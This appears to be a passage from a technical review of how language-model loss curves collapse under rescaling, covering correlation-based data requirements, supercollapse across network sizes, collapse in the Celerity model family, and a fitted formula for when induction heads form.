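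The horizontal rescaling is the more independent part of the test. Counting tokens gives β without training any network, whereas γ comes from the losses of trained networks, including those whose curves the rescaling is meant to align. Multiplying by n^γ therefore brings the flat ends of the short-context curves to the same height almost by construction. Still, γ seems to be a property of the text, since GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers gave values consistent with those from Mamba, a network without attention, and infini-gram, which predicts from counts of earlier sequences.

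On WikiText, the curves for more than 32 tokens of context are weaker evidence than they appear in the plots, since they hardly bend within the available data. Before the bend, the curves for different n coincide even without rescaling, because extra context makes no difference until the network can use it. There the two rescalings can compensate for each other, so the unbent curves can confirm the ratio of the exponents but not β itself.

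The LLaMA-style networks on TinyStories were a clear exception. Their curves lined up best with β at about 0.65, nearly four standard errors below the measured 0.88. The formula would then predict an overall exponent of 0.25, but the networks' overall loss remained compatible with 0.185. The two predictions come from the same mechanism, so it is odd that only one held with the measured β. Cagnetta and colleagues leave this for future work.

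Another difficulty is that the derivation concerns the loss above the floor H_∞, but the plots rescale the whole loss, and γ comes from a power-law fit to it. This matters unless the floor is low. For example, 1 + 3/√n falls from 4 to 1.75 between n = 1 and n = 16. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.30, although the part above the floor has an exponent of 0.5. The measured γ may therefore be an effective exponent. It could still predict the overall loss over the same range, because the measured learning curves also include the floor, but the prediction would fail at larger data sizes.

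The measured exponent on TinyStories falls when the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this as the usable distance approaches the network's maximum context, but a floor would have the same effect. Even with their largest datasets, the network could use only a few tens of tokens of context. They leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

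The study goes beyond an ordinary collapse by measuring a cause for the shift exponent. Others can test this explanation on another text by counting its token pairs, predicting how far the curves will shift, and then training the networks.

### Artificial grammars as the starting point

The idea that correlations set the data requirement came from work on artificial languages. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, generated sequences from a tree. A rule replaces the symbol at the top with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of these with another pair, and the bottom row is the visible sequence. Each level has a vocabulary of v symbols, with m rules for each symbol. The network predicts the last token from all the others.

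Two tokens are correlated because they share an ancestor in the tree, and the correlation weakens the higher that ancestor is. Setting the correlation equal to the sampling noise gives the number of examples needed to detect an ancestor ℓ levels up:

P_ℓ = v × m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v).

The numerator counts the choices that determine the two tokens. There are v possible ancestors, m rules for the chosen ancestor, and m rules on each of the two branches at every level below it.

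With 32 symbols and 8 rules per symbol, the formula gives about 340 examples for the first level, 21,800 for the second and 1.4 million for the third. These levels let a model use 1, 3 and 7 preceding tokens, respectively. The loss of trained transformers fell in steps near the predicted sizes, although Cagnetta and Wyart describe the agreement as qualitative. Each new level takes 64 times as much data and roughly doubles the usable context, so the data required grows approximately as the sixth power of context length. Memorising whole sequences would take exponentially more data as their length increases.

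With this grammar, learning each level produces a sudden drop in the loss, and many such drops in succession approximate a smooth power-law learning curve.

Cagnetta and Wyart also looked for the hidden symbols inside trained networks. They replaced part of a sequence with another that the same hidden symbol could have produced, and compared the effect on the network's internal activity with the effect of changing the symbol itself. At small data sizes the two changes had similar effects. Near the predicted data size P_ℓ, the layers above level ℓ stopped responding to the first change but still responded to the second, so they had begun to represent the hidden symbol regardless of which sequence the grammar had produced from it. This measurement is an order parameter for the proposed mechanism. The test used convolutional networks whose connections matched the shape of the tree, which probably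 made the symbols easier to find.

The same study tried the idea on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, one character at a time. In Shakespeare, correlations weakened with distance with an exponent of about 1.4. This predicts a shift exponent of 2.8, so doubling the context should require about seven times as much data. The loss curves for contexts of 1 to 15 characters collapsed when shifted using that exponent. However, the vertical rescaling used an exponent fitted to the loss curves, which the 2026 derivation replaced with one based on the conditional entropy.

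Cagnetta and Wyart have no proof that a network trained by gradient descent must follow their strategy. Their grammar also uses trees of fixed shape and rules of equal probability, unlike natural language.

### Networks of different sizes

In the next case, a theory predicts that curves will collapse but does not explain how the networks learn. A larger network can reach a lower loss but needs more computation per training step, so each computing budget has a best combination of network size and training length. Qiu and colleagues varied network size p, trained each network for the length that makes best use of a computing budget, and divided training time by that length.

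To find the best training length for each network, they first trained every network at a constant learning rate, usually with five random seeds, and found the size with the lowest loss for each amount of computing. These lowest losses form a curve called the compute-optimal frontier. They then fitted a power law to the best sizes, which gave the training lengths. The exponent that collapses the curves is therefore fixed before anyone examines the collapse, although it comes from the same kind of training run.

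The networks included transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, which predicted either the next pixel in small images or the next character in records of chess games. Simpler networks learned an artificial mathematical function. When the learning rate decreased to zero during training, the spread between the rescaled curves fell below the random variation between runs of a single network. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse, and it lasted for as much as the last half of training.

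The spread can be smaller than the noise because each curve is divided by its own final loss. Suppose an unlucky run has a loss 2% above average late in training and 1.9% above average at the end. Dividing the late loss by the final loss leaves a difference of only 0.1%. A falling learning rate helps because each step then adds less new noise, so a run that is above average stays above it by nearly the same proportion.

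### Why power laws are enough

A short calculation shows where the collapse comes from. Suppose the loss after training on t tokens is

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν),

where the units absorb any constant factors. The cost of training is proportional to t × p. At the best compromise for a given cost, μ × t^(−μ) equals ν × p^(−ν), so the two reducible parts of the loss stay in a fixed ratio as networks grow. After a fraction x of training, the loss above L₀, divided by its final value, is

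(r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1), where r = ν/μ.

The result no longer depends on network size. If μ and ν are both 0.5, every network's reducible loss after a quarter of its training is 1.5 times its final value. The curves would also collapse if every network trained for twice or half the optimal length, because multiplying all the lengths by a constant still leaves the two parts of the loss in the same ratio for every network.

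Qiu and colleagues also prove that if the curves collapse, the frontier must be a power law. On logarithmic axes, rescaling moves a curve without changing its slope, so curves that collapse must all have had the same slope at the end of training. Each curve is tangent to the frontier at that point, so the frontier has a constant slope and is therefore a power law. In the other direction, a power-law frontier guarantees only that the curves agree near the end of training. The proof also assumes that a network could have trained past its best point, which may not be true when the learning rate reaches zero at that point.

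The formula with two power laws fits training only when the learning rate is constant. For other schedules, Qiu and colleagues used a simple model of the noise that random batches add to training. With one fitted constant, the model predicted the loss curves for several schedules and network sizes. In this model, changing the schedule changes every rescaled curve in the same way, so curves that collapse under one schedule also collapse under another.

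Poorly chosen settings break the collapse. In one test, Qiu and colleagues gave all the simpler networks the same learning rate instead of adjusting it for width. The smaller networks' final losses were almost identical either way, but the rescaled curves no longer matched. Checking for collapse can therefore reveal problems that don't show up in the final losses.

The collapse reveals much less about mechanism, because the calculation starts from power laws in training length and network size, and any process that produces those laws will give the same collapse. Cagnetta and colleagues list several possible origins for such laws, including separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law and networks that store more features than they have dimensions. Their own theory, based on correlations at growing distances, adds another. These explanations can all lead to the same formula, so better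 agreement between the rescaled curves would not help to choose among them.

### Families of large language models

Qiu and colleagues asked for tests on larger models with more realistic training. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such tests at the chip company Cerebras on Celerity, a family of language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They changed width, depth, batch size and other settings together as the models grew.

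They found that the curves collapse only if three things match across sizes: the learning-rate schedule, the number of training tokens per parameter, and the timescale of AdamW, a common variant of the Adam optimizer. The timescale is the share of training over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. In Meta's Llama-2 family, the tokens per parameter and the timescale both varied with size, and the curves did not collapse.

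The curves of Celerity models trained on 80 tokens per parameter collapsed tightly, although the usual estimate of the compute-optimal number is about 20. This agrees with the calculation by Qiu and colleagues if the optimal number of tokens grows in proportion to model size, since 80 tokens per parameter is then a constant multiple of the optimum. The conditions that Bergsma and colleagues give for collapse only require the settings to match across models, so the curves of a family in which every model had the same poor timescale should collapse too, even though they call collapse a signature of compute-efficient training.

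The two studies also rescaled the loss differently. Qiu and colleagues had to subtract the estimated floor, but Bergsma and colleagues got the best alignment by dividing the whole loss by its final value. Leaving the floor in makes differences between models look smaller. If the final loss is 2.0 and the floor is 1.7, two models that differ by 10% in the reducible part differ by only 1.5% in total loss. The two studies' collapses are therefore hard to compare by eye.

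At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models drifted from the common curve late in training. Their loss fell more than expected on the training data but matched forecasts on other text.

The practical benefits do not depend on any theory of learning. In a run with 1.8 billion parameters, a problem was visible in the raw loss only after 90% of training. Comparing the run with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that it had started to go wrong at about 60%. The job had restarted on a different allocation of hardware at that point, and the team traced the fault to a numerical error that occurred only when the batch was divided in certain ways. After they fixed the error and restarted from an earlier point, the run followed the reference curve closely.

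Bergsma and colleagues also used small models to predict the final loss of large runs early in training. These predictions let them pick a nearly optimal setting for one optimizer parameter after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. Choosing the run with the lowest loss so far failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

### When induction heads form

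An attention head is one of the parallel units a transformer uses to look back at earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that copies patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" has just appeared again, the head attends to the "B" and makes it a more likely prediction. Induction heads form abruptly, early in training. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) looked for a formula that uses settings known before training starts to predict when these heads form.

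They measured how strongly the best head in each network attended to the right token when a random sequence appeared twice. To each curve they fitted three connected straight lines, for the initial plateau, the rise and the later plateau, and took the first joint as the transition point. Over 35 models, the number of updates U before the transition was about

U = 575,500 / (B^0.369 × C^0.616),

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The models had between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and size made no detectable difference. The uncertainty is fairly large, though. The confidence interval would allow the largest models to make the transition almost twice as early or as late as the smallest. All those above 350 million parameters also shared a single combination of batch and context size.

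Both exponents lie between 0, the value expected if only the number of updates mattered, and 1, the value expected if only the amount of data did. Doubling the batch size makes the transition come about 23% earlier when measured in updates and about 55% later when measured in tokens.

Aoyama and colleagues tested the formula on settings not used to fit it by repeatedly fitting it to 28 models and predicting the other seven. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out groups. They also report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of training tokens, but this is less informative because both token counts are the number of updates multiplied by B × C. Even a formula that predicted the same number of updates for every model would show some correlation.

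Six of the settings have results from three random seeds. The next table compares their average transition points with the formula.

| Batch size | Context size | Updates, formula | Updates, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 800 | 810 |

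The formula's predictions are all within about 40% of the observed values, which vary 25-fold, but the errors have a pattern. With a batch size of 16, the exponent for context size is 0.80 between 64 and 256 tokens, 0.53 between 256 and 1,024, and 0.16 between 1,024 and 2,048. Variation between random seeds is much too small to explain this drop. The exponent for batch size also seems to fall, from 0.58 to 0.13, but those values are less certain because the saved copies of the large-batch models are far apart in training. Both fitted exponents are therefore effective exponents, and the formula is likely to predict too early a transition for very long contexts.

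Aoyama and colleagues suggest a reason. A longer context provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs, but it also makes the right token harder to find. Once the two benefits level off, the added difficulty could delay the transition, as it does in the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues. In one series of runs, the transition did seem to come later at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues present this explanation as plausible but untested, and derive neither exponent from it.

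The exponents also depend on how the transition is measured. If it is taken as the point where the model's predictions of repeated tokens become accurate, the exponents are 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context size. The formula does not predict whether induction heads form. None appeared with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and Aoyama and colleagues left those models out of the fit. In separate experiments with 60 models, the heads formed only if tokens recurred often enough and the same token followed them reliably enough.

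An error of 40% matters little for some purposes, such as deciding when to save copies of a model for later study. The first public copies of the OLMo language models were saved after about 4 billion training tokens, when their induction heads had probably already formed. A rough forecast would be enough to schedule earlier copies.
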